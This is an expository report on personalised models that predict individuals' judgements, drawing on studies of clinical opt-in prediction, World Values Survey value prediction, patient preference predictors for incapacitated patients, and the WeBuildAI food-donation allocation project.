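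One system predicts deaths in intensive care and can ask for a patient's HIV status and age. It tells patients over 30 who report being HIV-positive that giving their age should reduce the error by 21.5 percentage points. For younger HIV-positive patients, age does not improve the prediction, so the system does not ask for it.

On six clinical datasets, these systems had lower overall error than standard personalised models and requested less data. For sleep apnoea, letting people opt out reduced the standard model's error rate only from 29.1% to 28.9%, but choosing between several models for each group reduced it to 24.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better models rather than from letting people opt out. On one heart disease dataset, one group still got significantly worse predictions than it would have without personal data.

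No patients in this study chose whether to report a trait. Joren and colleagues assumed that people weigh the benefit of reporting a trait against the drawbacks, and that the drawbacks are small in these medical tasks. When the drawbacks are larger, an opt-in system can leave a large gap between groups. Suppose the 20 minority users in the earlier example can reach 70% accuracy only by revealing their religion, and half of them refuse. The minority's average is then 50%, although the system has harmed nobody.

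The expected gain in these systems is also an average for a group, and predicting it for an individual may be much harder. *HB-PVI* (2026), a study of software that recognises people's activities, tried to predict who would be worse off after personalising. For all four methods of personalising, its predictions were less accurate than giving everyone the average risk of harm. People for whom the population model worked badly weren't noticeably more likely to gain either. With ten labels per person, the correlation between the model's performance and the gain was only −0.06. If the same is true of value-relevant judgements, an agent could tell Alice how much users gain on average, but not whether she will gain.

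### Predicting the answers of people around the world

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, measured both accuracy and fairness with data from the World Values Survey, which covers people's social, political and religious views in many countries. They turned 93,279 people's answers to 253 questions into statements such as "I believe in hell". Many of the questions are about what people value or believe in general, but some come close to value-relevant judgements, such as whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits one isn't entitled to.

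A model received up to 200 of a person's statements and predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions. The experiment covered 800 people, three different sets of 39 questions and two levels of detail in the answers. A broad answer might show only whether someone worries about losing their job, while a detailed one shows how much.

| Method | Broad answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
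| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic traits only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the 24 most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o, given 200 statements from each person, did worse than a population baseline that always gave the most common answer. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on other people's answers, beat that baseline by about 10 percentage points on broad answers and 12 on detailed ones. Its training data included none of the people in the test, unlike in the study of posts on X.

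Some of this gain may come from recognising which part of the world someone lives in. The results don't include a baseline that gives the most common answer in the person's country, which would show how much of the gain comes from this.

To measure fairness, Jiang and colleagues introduced the *Value Inequity Index*. For each demographic dimension, such as income or education, they calculated a model's accuracy for every group and took the standard deviation of these figures. The index is the average of these standard deviations across all dimensions, so 0 means the model is equally accurate for all groups. If a model correctly predicted 60% of men's answers and 66% of women's, the standard deviation for sex would be 3.

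Models with the same accuracy could differ considerably on the index. Llama 3.1 70B and a version of GPT-4o were both right 63.7% of the time, but Llama scored 1.94 and GPT-4o 2.87. Fine-tuning reduced the smaller Llama model's score from 2.97 to 2.22. Accuracy rose most in South America, where it had been lowest. It increased by 18 percentage points there, compared with 13 in Oceania. The differences between groups didn't shrink on every dimension, though. For citizenship, the standard deviation rose from 2.44 to 3.51.

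The researchers didn't calculate the index for the most common answer, so we know that fine-tuning made one personalised model fairer by this measure, but not whether that model was fairer than a population model.

The index also has weaknesses as a measure of fairness. A model that chose answers at random would score close to 0 because it would be almost equally bad for everyone. Chance variation in small groups also raises the score. The 800 test participants came from more than 70 countries, about 11 per country on average, so each country's accuracy would vary by roughly a percentage point even if all countries were equally easy to predict.

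Some groups are also easier to predict because their members agree more. Respondents in Oceania, who all lived in New Zealand, gave more similar answers than those on other continents. Higher accuracy there doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents their individual views any better.

Accuracy also depends on who supplies the training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained a separate model for each continent, most did best or second best on people from that continent. But a model trained on data from all continents did as well or better everywhere, so a small group may gain from sharing a varied training set with others.

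### Who has to do more work

Some users may have to label more items than others before a personalised model is equally accurate for them. Under the pooling formula from the earlier statistical example, a model with *n* labels from a user corrects for *n*/(*n* + 3) of that user's average deviation. A user who rates everything 1 point below average needs to give 3 labels to reduce the expected remaining deviation to half a point, while a user who rates everything 4 points below average needs to give 21.

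People whose judgements depend more on context may also need to supply more data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) presents a model that predicts which personal data users will let an AI agent access. Its predictions improved as users made more decisions, but some users remained harder to predict. Among users predicted with high accuracy, 30.6% gave permission at nearly the same rate in different areas of life, compared with 11.1% of those predicted with low accuracy. Recommendations based on similar users were right 99.5% of the time for the high-accuracy group, but only 89.5% for the low-accuracy group.

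Users also differ in how much time they can spare. Providing seventy labels or spending a quarter of an hour in dialogue may be a minor inconvenience for one user but too much for a parent with two jobs. Asking for reasons also favours people who find it easy to describe their preferences, especially in the language the software uses. The study in which reasons improved predictions about chatbot replies included only professional annotators. Most studies in which users shaped a model recruited students, professionals or people willing to spend an hour or more, so they can't show how much less practised or busier users would gain.

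Answering the same question can be riskier for some people than for others. Reporting that one is HIV-negative usually carries little risk, while a positive answer could do serious harm if it leaked. Stating one's religion is riskier for a member of a persecuted minority. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore argue that a model that uses people's reported HIV status should improve predictions for HIV-positive people in particular, not only on average.

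### Whether a few questions can replace sensitive traits

A developer might avoid this problem by asking a few well-chosen questions about people's judgements instead of their traits. Suppose that, in the invented example with 80 typical and 20 unusual users, the agent asks everyone to label five randomly chosen evenings. It then builds a personal model only for users whose labels the population model predicted correctly at most twice. It would keep the population model for 99% of the typical users and switch to personal models for 84% of the unusual ones. Average accuracy would be about 85%, close to the best possible 86%, and nobody would have to reveal a trait. But the five labels would only identify the unusual users, who would then have to supply more labels for their personal models.

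Real differences between people are usually smaller and harder to detect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tried to predict which AI responses people would prefer, using a median of six conversations per person. Personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better population model improved it by 1.11. The study did find stable differences between people, but six conversations were apparently too few to learn them well enough to improve the predictions much. Demographic information lowered accuracy.

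The survey data also suggest that demographic traits are unnecessary if a model has enough other information. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted broad answers correctly 60.6% of the time from 50 value statements and 60.3% of the time from demographic traits alone. Adding the traits to the statements did not significantly improve accuracy. However, 50 statements is a lot, and the researchers drew them at random. Weaker models gained more from traits, probably because they made less use of the statements.

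Short histories can work better for privacy judgements, which concern what people are willing to share in a particular context. In *CIDER* (2026), giving language models six of a user's past decisions improved overall accuracy. A model can err by sharing something the user wanted to keep private or by withholding something they would have shared, and the first error can do more harm. Most of the models tested made one of these errors less often but the other more often. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both in every type of situation.

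Choosing the profile questions carefully may improve accuracy only a little. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) built a written profile of each person from their earlier answers. On one dataset, profiles based only on questions about behaviour predicted up to 87% of individual answers correctly, compared with 85% for a random mixture of questions. Some of this accuracy required no personal information. On one easy question, the profiles predicted 50 of 54 people's answers correctly, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been correct for 47.

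Answers to value questions may also reveal traits that a developer hoped not to ask about. Jiang and colleagues tested how well answers on one subject predict answers on another. Without any statements from the person, GPT-4o predicted 37% of answers about religion correctly. With 20 of the person's statements about ethics, such as whether suicide is justifiable, it predicted 64% correctly. With nine statements about religion, it predicted 76%. Part of the increase may come from learning how survey respondents differ from the model's default assumptions. Still, an agent that doesn't ask about religion may be able to infer much about a user's religious views from their other answers, and the user may not realise that they have disclosed those views.

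## What people accept: surveys, interviews and use

People may not want anyone to act on a model's predictions of their judgements, even if the predictions are accurate and fair. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because doctors must sometimes treat patients who can no longer say what they want. Since 2007, researchers have debated whether software should help work out what such a patient would have chosen.

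### Patients who can no longer decide

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Doctors resuscitated her, but she had severe brain damage, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no advance directive, a document stating what treatment a person wants if they lose the ability to decide. Her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

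In many countries, when a patient cannot decide, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, decides according to the principle of *substituted judgement*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this principle into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

The surrogate already makes a kind of personalised prediction, drawing on years of knowing the patient. The first alternative to the surrogate was a rule based on what the US public would want. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, this preliminary rule could not take account of a patient's age or gender, or of religious and cultural groups whose preferences differ from the general population's.

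In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the *patient preference predictor* (PPP). Researchers would ask a large sample of people what treatment they would want in various situations, record traits such as age, gender and religion, and use the correlations between traits and preferences to predict an incapacitated patient's choice. Medical writers call this a population-based method, but in this report's terms it is a personalised model whose only information about the patient is their traits.

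Earp and colleagues want to replace or supplement the traits with material from the patient. Their *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4) would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and earlier treatment decisions. Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping histories by using the records more often during training. The P4 would also estimate how certain the patient would have been and how much she would have wanted her family involved.

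| Method | Data about the patient | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule from public preferences | None | Population |
| PPP | Traits such as age and gender | Personalised |
| P4 | The patient's own texts, records and choices | Personalised |
| Planning agent that the patient trains in advance | Answers to scenarios, and corrections | User-involved |

### How accurate surrogates and predictors are

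A systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* found that surrogates wrongly predicted patients' wishes in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues report that surrogates did only slightly better than chance when it was medically unclear which treatment was best. Predictions matter most in these cases, because doctors can't simply choose the best treatment.

The data in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* can be used to compare family carers' predictions with a simple population rule. Sixty people with early dementia said whether they would want each of three treatments in three situations, and their carers predicted the answers. The population rule always predicts the patients' most common answer, and the last column of the table shows how often it would be right.

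| Situation | Treatment | Patients who wanted it | Carers who predicted "yes" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | Antibiotics | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| As today | Resuscitation | 88% | 83% | 88% |
| As today | Tube feeding | 65% | 51% | 65% |
| Severe stroke with coma | Antibiotics | 47% | 29% | 53% |
| Severe stroke with coma | Resuscitation | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| Severe stroke with coma | Tube feeding | 38% | 27% | 62% |
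| Advanced cancer | Antibiotics | 47% | 56% | 53% |
| Advanced cancer | Resuscitation | 30% | 32% | 70% |
| Advanced cancer | Tube feeding | 37% | 37% | 63% |

On average, the rule would be right 69% of the time, about as often as surrogates in the systematic review. That figure is slightly too high, because the rule is based on the same answers it predicts. The rule does best on questions where nearly everyone agreed. For antibiotics after a severe stroke, it would be wrong about almost half the patients.

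Carers did no better than chance on tube feeding in the patient's current state. The reported kappa of −0.02 implies that about 49% of their predictions were right, compared with 65% for the rule. The study also reports 20% agreement for this question, which is inconsistent with that kappa. For tube feeding in advanced cancer, the carers' total matched the patients' exactly, but the totals could have been equal even if the carers' predictions had been unrelated to the patients' answers. In that case, only about 53% of the individual predictions would have been correct.

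Earp and colleagues think a PPP may well be more accurate than most relatives. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that Rid and Wendler's accuracy claim was about an "average person". A patient with unusual wishes might do better with a relative who knows about them. Researchers did not publish the first machine-learning PPP until September 2025. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes it as a proof of concept, based on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland.

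Nobody had built or tested a P4 when Earp and colleagues proposed it. Their evidence was that language models fine-tuned on philosophers' writings could imitate how those philosophers argue, but imitating someone's arguments is different from predicting which treatment they would choose. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a more relevant test, in which GPT-4 was given some of a patient's choices between treatments and predicted the rest. It was right about 70% of the time in the first two experiments. In a third, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

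Cheng considers this comparable to the accuracy of surrogates, but the tasks may be very different. In what appears to be an earlier report of the same work, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real choices about cancer care. They chose between options that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. A surrogate has to predict the wishes of a real person, who may never have thought about the question. If most people would choose the option with longer survival, a model could predict many choices correctly without any sample answers from the patient. Researchers would have to compare GPT-4 with such a model to find out what the sample answers add.

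### The objection from autonomy

Some philosophers would object to a PPP even if it were always right. They argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means basing decisions on the reasons and values she would have considered. Suppose most women of her age and background would refuse artificial feeding. This may be good evidence of what she would choose, but it isn't a reason she would have given for refusing.

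Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 avoids much of this problem because it learns from what the patient wrote and did, so its predictions should reflect her own reasons more directly. This is only partly convincing, because a fine-tuned language model still relies on what it learned from millions of other people's texts and may not use her data the way she would have. It might predict a refusal because people who write like her tend to refuse, not because of anything she believed.

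*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a different problem. A model is unnecessary if a patient's messages clearly state what she would want, because her family can read them, and it can't help if the messages contain nothing relevant. However, many patients probably fall between these extremes. They may have left hundreds of weak clues over the years, such as remarks about a grandparent's last months or a dislike of depending on others. A model could combine more of these clues than a relative could remember, but only a test can show whether the combination predicts treatment choices.

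In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues emphasise that many of these decisions have no medically superior option. The right choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits, so doctors can't decide by following a medical standard.

Other critics object that a sizeable minority of people may have no preference about a particular treatment, and that many would rather trust a relative's judgement than control the decision in advance. For those who would rather trust a relative, following even an accurate prediction could go against what they wanted most. Designers could meet this objection by also asking people, or estimating, how they want others to decide for them. If a patient had agreed to a PPP in advance, using it would also respect her autonomy in one important way, even though its data came from other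 people.

### What patients, relatives and doctors say

Many patients would accept a PPP, at least in principle. Between 2009 and 2011, 1,169 patients at George Washington University Hospital completed a questionnaire about losing the ability to make decisions. Wendler, Wesley and colleagues used it in *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* to study whom patients want to decide for them. When asked about a car accident that left them unable to decide, 78.9% said they would want a PPP to be part of the decision process and 15.2% said they would not. Those in favour hoped to receive the treatment they preferred, or to make things easier for their relatives.

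Respondents accepted using a prediction as one part of a decision that people would still make, which is a much smaller step than letting software decide. About 40% of the patients who received the questionnaire didn't complete it, and they may have been less interested in the idea than those who did.

In *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014) found that no single goal for such decisions had priority for a clear majority of the same patients. However, most would choose a method that predicted their wishes more accurately over one that caused their family less stress, so they might accept a PPP that upset their relatives.

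In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, people who had made decisions for someone else thought that a patient preference predictor (PPP) was a good idea but that they should decide how to use it. Several said they would not use a PPP even if it made predictions more accurate, because they had chosen what they thought was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* treats this "best interests" approach as a recognised alternative to substituted judgement.

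Doctors seem more sceptical than patients. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany. The doctors imagined that, in a few years, a program in their hospital would predict patients' preferences from clinical, demographic and personal information in medical records. Doctors or relatives could use the prediction if there was no valid advance directive and the patient's wishes were largely unknown.

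The doctors didn't reject the program outright, but they were hesitant and had a better opinion of clinical ethics services, in which trained people discuss a difficult case with staff and relatives. In their written comments, they mentioned these advantages and risks most often:

| Hoped-for advantage | Doctors | Feared risk | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Loss of the human element | 146 |
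| More objectivity and less bias | 88 | Too much reliance on the program | 55 |
| Better procedures in general | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

Few doctors listed wrong predictions as a risk, so better accuracy alone might not change many minds. The fear of relying too much on the program also casts doubt on the usual safeguard of having a person make the final decision. Doctors who know that a program is usually more accurate than relatives may find it hard to let a relative overrule it.

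Some of the doctors' objections apply mainly to models with little personal data. One doctor warned that a statistical program might capture only people near the average. Another pointed out that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and would want full treatment. A PPP that learns from ex situ judgements, made by healthy people imagining an illness, may wrongly predict that someone who already lives with the condition, and so judges it in situ, would refuse treatment.

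Another comment was that patients have a right to make irrational decisions, and that an objective program would ignore this right. This would be a good objection to software that recommends the most sensible treatment, but a personalised model that works well should predict an unusual choice if the patient would have made one.

More recent research also shows that people distinguish AI that assists from AI that decides. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* questioned 21 members of patient and family advisory councils. On a 1-to-5 scale, they agreed that AI has a role in healthcare (4.29 on average) but strongly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). The sample was small and highly educated, and the questions were about medical AI in general.

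None of these surveys compares a PPP with a P4 or with a model that patients help to build, so we can't tell from them whether people would find a more personal model more acceptable. The American patients and surrogates judged only the PPP, and the German doctors compared one imagined program with human ethics support. People might prefer a more personal model because it reflects their own words, or dislike it because software would have to read their emails.

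### Training a model while one can still decide

A user-involved model could reduce both concerns, since people would choose what to tell it instead of having their old social media posts quietly analysed. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project in Singapore is developing an assistant of this kind, which presents scenarios to a person and learns how priorities such as long life, comfort and independence change with the situation.

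In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people tried a prototype meant to learn to make end-of-life decisions for them. They set their preferences and then worked through five scenarios. Nine changed at least one preference along the way. Their views on lifestyle stayed the same, but they often changed their goals of care, or how much pain and cost they would accept. One participant lowered both the pain and the cost setting from 5 to 1 after a scenario about resuscitation.

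This participant said that the scenarios revealed small differences that a multiple-choice form would have missed. A model trained on the first answers alone would have learned preferences that most participants later revised. But the scenarios may have created preferences as well as revealed them, as may other dialogues that train a model, so it is hard to know which answers to trust, and nobody can ask a patient again once they have lost the ability to decide.

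Participants also imagined different relationships with such an agent, which the researchers grouped into four roles. These differ in how much control the person keeps and how independently the agent acts. Asking whether people accept "AI decisions" may therefore be too crude, because the same person could accept an agent that speaks for them in a family discussion and reject one that has the final say.

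### Whether stated wishes lead to use

Survey answers about an imagined system are a weak guide to what people will do. Advance directives let people record their wishes in their own words, but Earp and colleagues note that most people never write one. Many of the patients who say they want a PPP might therefore never spend an evening training a planning agent. A model that needs no effort from the patient, such as a PPP, would reach more people, though it would draw on less information about each of them.

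The German survey gives similar reason for caution about professional users. Of the doctors without access to a clinical ethics service, 91.8% thought they needed one, but only 59.3% of those with access had ever used it. These are different doctors, and some of those with access may not have had a suitable case. Still, a developer who looked only at how many doctors said they needed a service would have overestimated how many use it.

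The same caution applies to content filters, even though most of the YouTube creators in the Promptimizer study wanted to keep using theirs. The number of people who set up a filter without being asked, and still correct it months later, would be a better measure than such statements. But records of use are also ambiguous, because someone who never changes a setting may be satisfied with it or may not know it exists.

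### Deciding who should get a kidney

People may want something different from a model when a judgement affects strangers than when it concerns their own treatment, as an advance directive does. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public in 2024 about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee where they could propose whatever system they thought best. They discussed which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices.

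Two of the comparisons came from the earlier kidney studies, in which people often changed their answers when they saw the same pair again. In the interviews, participants rarely weighed all six features in the descriptions. They tended to ignore features they considered irrelevant, then dismiss small differences, and then choose by the feature that mattered most to them or by counting points for each patient.

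People who used the same method could reach opposite conclusions. In one comparison, a participant chose the patient who would gain more years of life, while another thought the advantages cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. Others used the same feature for different reasons. Some took a long wait to mean that the patient needed a kidney urgently, while others thought it only fair to help those who had waited longest.

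Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple model can't represent. Many models of moral judgement are linear:

score of a patient = (weight of years gained × years gained) + (weight of dependents × number of dependents) + …

One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. Suppose this participant gives 6 points for the first dependent and none for the second. A linear model has to give the same number of points for each. At 3 points each, it underweights the difference between no dependents and one, and overweights the difference between one and two. Some participants also gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, which contradicts the linear model's assumption that each feature has a fixed weight.

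Keswani and colleagues conclude that models should represent how each person decides as well as the result. Participants' explanations did differ a great deal, but interviews can't show how many predictions a simple model would get wrong, or whether an individual model would be more accurate than a shared one. The explanations may also be incomplete. Most participants said that assigning weights came closest to what they did, but couldn't say what the weights were. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their choices.

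At the end, the researchers asked whether AI could help medical professionals with these decisions. Thirteen participants thought it could be useful, but 17 wanted caution and considerable human oversight. One participant worried that an AI wouldn't think the way they did, which is an argument for a personal model. Others hoped an AI would be more objective than they were. They suspected that their own views were biased, for instance because having children made them favour patients with dependents, and a perfectly accurate model of their judgments would reproduce that bias.

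### When people's models disagree

If Alice's agent correctly predicts that she dislikes cards, it can suggest a walk, and her friends can still play. The prediction is enough because only Alice's enjoyment is at stake. In one of the comparisons between two patients who needed the same kidney, 14 of the 20 participants chose patient A and six chose patient B. Perfect models of all 20 participants would reproduce this split, and someone would still have to decide whose judgement should prevail.

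A population model faces this question too. If it learns from majority labels, it gives the kidney to patient A and so applies majority rule, even though no one chose that rule. Personal models at least show that people disagree. Some participants also found it hard to separate the two kinds of judgement. When Keswani and colleagues asked how they had decided, many described the policy they would recommend to a hospital. A person may use one rule for their own choice and think another would be fairer for everyone.

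Many applications fall between private and shared decisions. A filter that hides comments in Alice's own feed mainly affects her, but one that deletes comments on her video channel also stops other people from reading them. Similarly, only an incapacitated patient receives the treatment chosen for her, but the choice also affects her family. Her interests and her family's often overlap, because most people consider their family's well-being when they think about their own treatment.

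### Letting personal models vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to combine personal models in a real organisation. For *WeBuildAI*, they worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. When a shop or canteen has food left over, a member of staff chooses an organisation to receive it and a volunteer drives it there. Staff handled more than 100 donations each on busy days and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

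The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which required a choice between efficiency (short drives) and equity (more food for poorer areas). Lee and colleagues put this choice to three staff members, representatives of eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors.

Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in eight features, including travel time, poverty in the area and the time since their last donation. The researchers used the answers to train a linear model for each person. Most participants then wrote a scoring rule, for example by giving more points to organisations in poorer areas. Thirteen answered another 50 to 100 questions afterwards to update their trained models.

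Fifteen participants completed every stage and chose between their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the model trained on their answers and five chose the rules they had written. *WeBuildAI* reports that, for 14 of these participants, the trained models predicted 83% of new answers on average and the written rules 78%. Many people had updated the trained model last, so it may have had the advantage of reflecting their latest views.

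Participants sometimes chose between models for reasons other than accuracy. One, from a recipient organisation, preferred his own rules, which were right 76% of the time, to a trained model that was right 90% of the time. He thought a policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A member of staff thought about travel time and other daily problems when she compared pairs of organisations, but gave more weight to poverty when she wrote rules. She chose the trained model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice.

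For every new donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the *Borda rule* combines the rankings by adding up points. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second earns 1 and last earns none. Suppose one model ranks a food pantry first, a shelter second and a school third, while another ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. The shelter wins with 3 points, ahead of the pantry with 2 and the school with 1.

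| Recipient | Points from the first model | Points from the second model | Total | Total if the first model counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Shelter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| School | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shelter wins if the two models count equally, but the pantry wins if the first model counts three times as much. The result depends on voting power as well as on how well the models represent people. All but one of the participants thought voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three staff members took part, each had about eight times as much influence as a donor.

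### Trust, fairness and what followed

Taking part seems to have increased trust. All participants said the charity's concern for fairness and its willingness to include different groups made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Eight felt more sympathy for the charity, some because they had experienced how hard the decisions were. Staff discovered that they had been using different criteria from each other, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed.

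For one volunteer, openness had the opposite effect and lowered her trust in the charity. She saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her, and concluded that their principles differed from hers. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she wondered whether others had put as much effort into their models as she had.

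These results can't show that personal models caused the increase in trust, because no comparison group attended meetings or answered a survey without building models. The participants had volunteered, spent many hours with the researchers and discussed the results with them. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people who made it. Users who only receive an algorithm's decisions would not have this contact with its makers.

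Lee and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality between recipient organisations with the Gini index, which is 0 if all receive the same number of donations and 100 if one receives everything.

| Measure | Staff decisions | Combined personal models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Share of donations for the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% | – |
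| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | – |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | – |

The algorithm distributed food more equally than busy staff did, sent it to poorer areas and made drives slightly shorter. This doesn't show that personal models work better than one shared model, because a single formula that gave points for poverty, short distances and a long time since the last donation might have done as well. The results came from a simulation in which organisations couldn't turn down food and volunteers couldn't refuse trips, so real results might be less favourable. Nearly all participants approved of leaving the final decision to a member of staff, who might know things the algorithm didn't.

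The people who ate the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues decided that these people knew too little about how the service worked, and also had no way to contact them, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. All but one of the participants were white. Personal models can only represent people who take part, and someone has to decide who takes part before the voting starts.

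Later projects have rarely given participants this much influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) draws on a review of 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviews with 12 of their authors. It found that most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. In Pittsburgh, participants shaped the individual models and the distribution of votes. But the researchers selected the eight features from those stakeholders had mentioned in an earlier study, and chose the Borda rule before asking participants what they thought of it.
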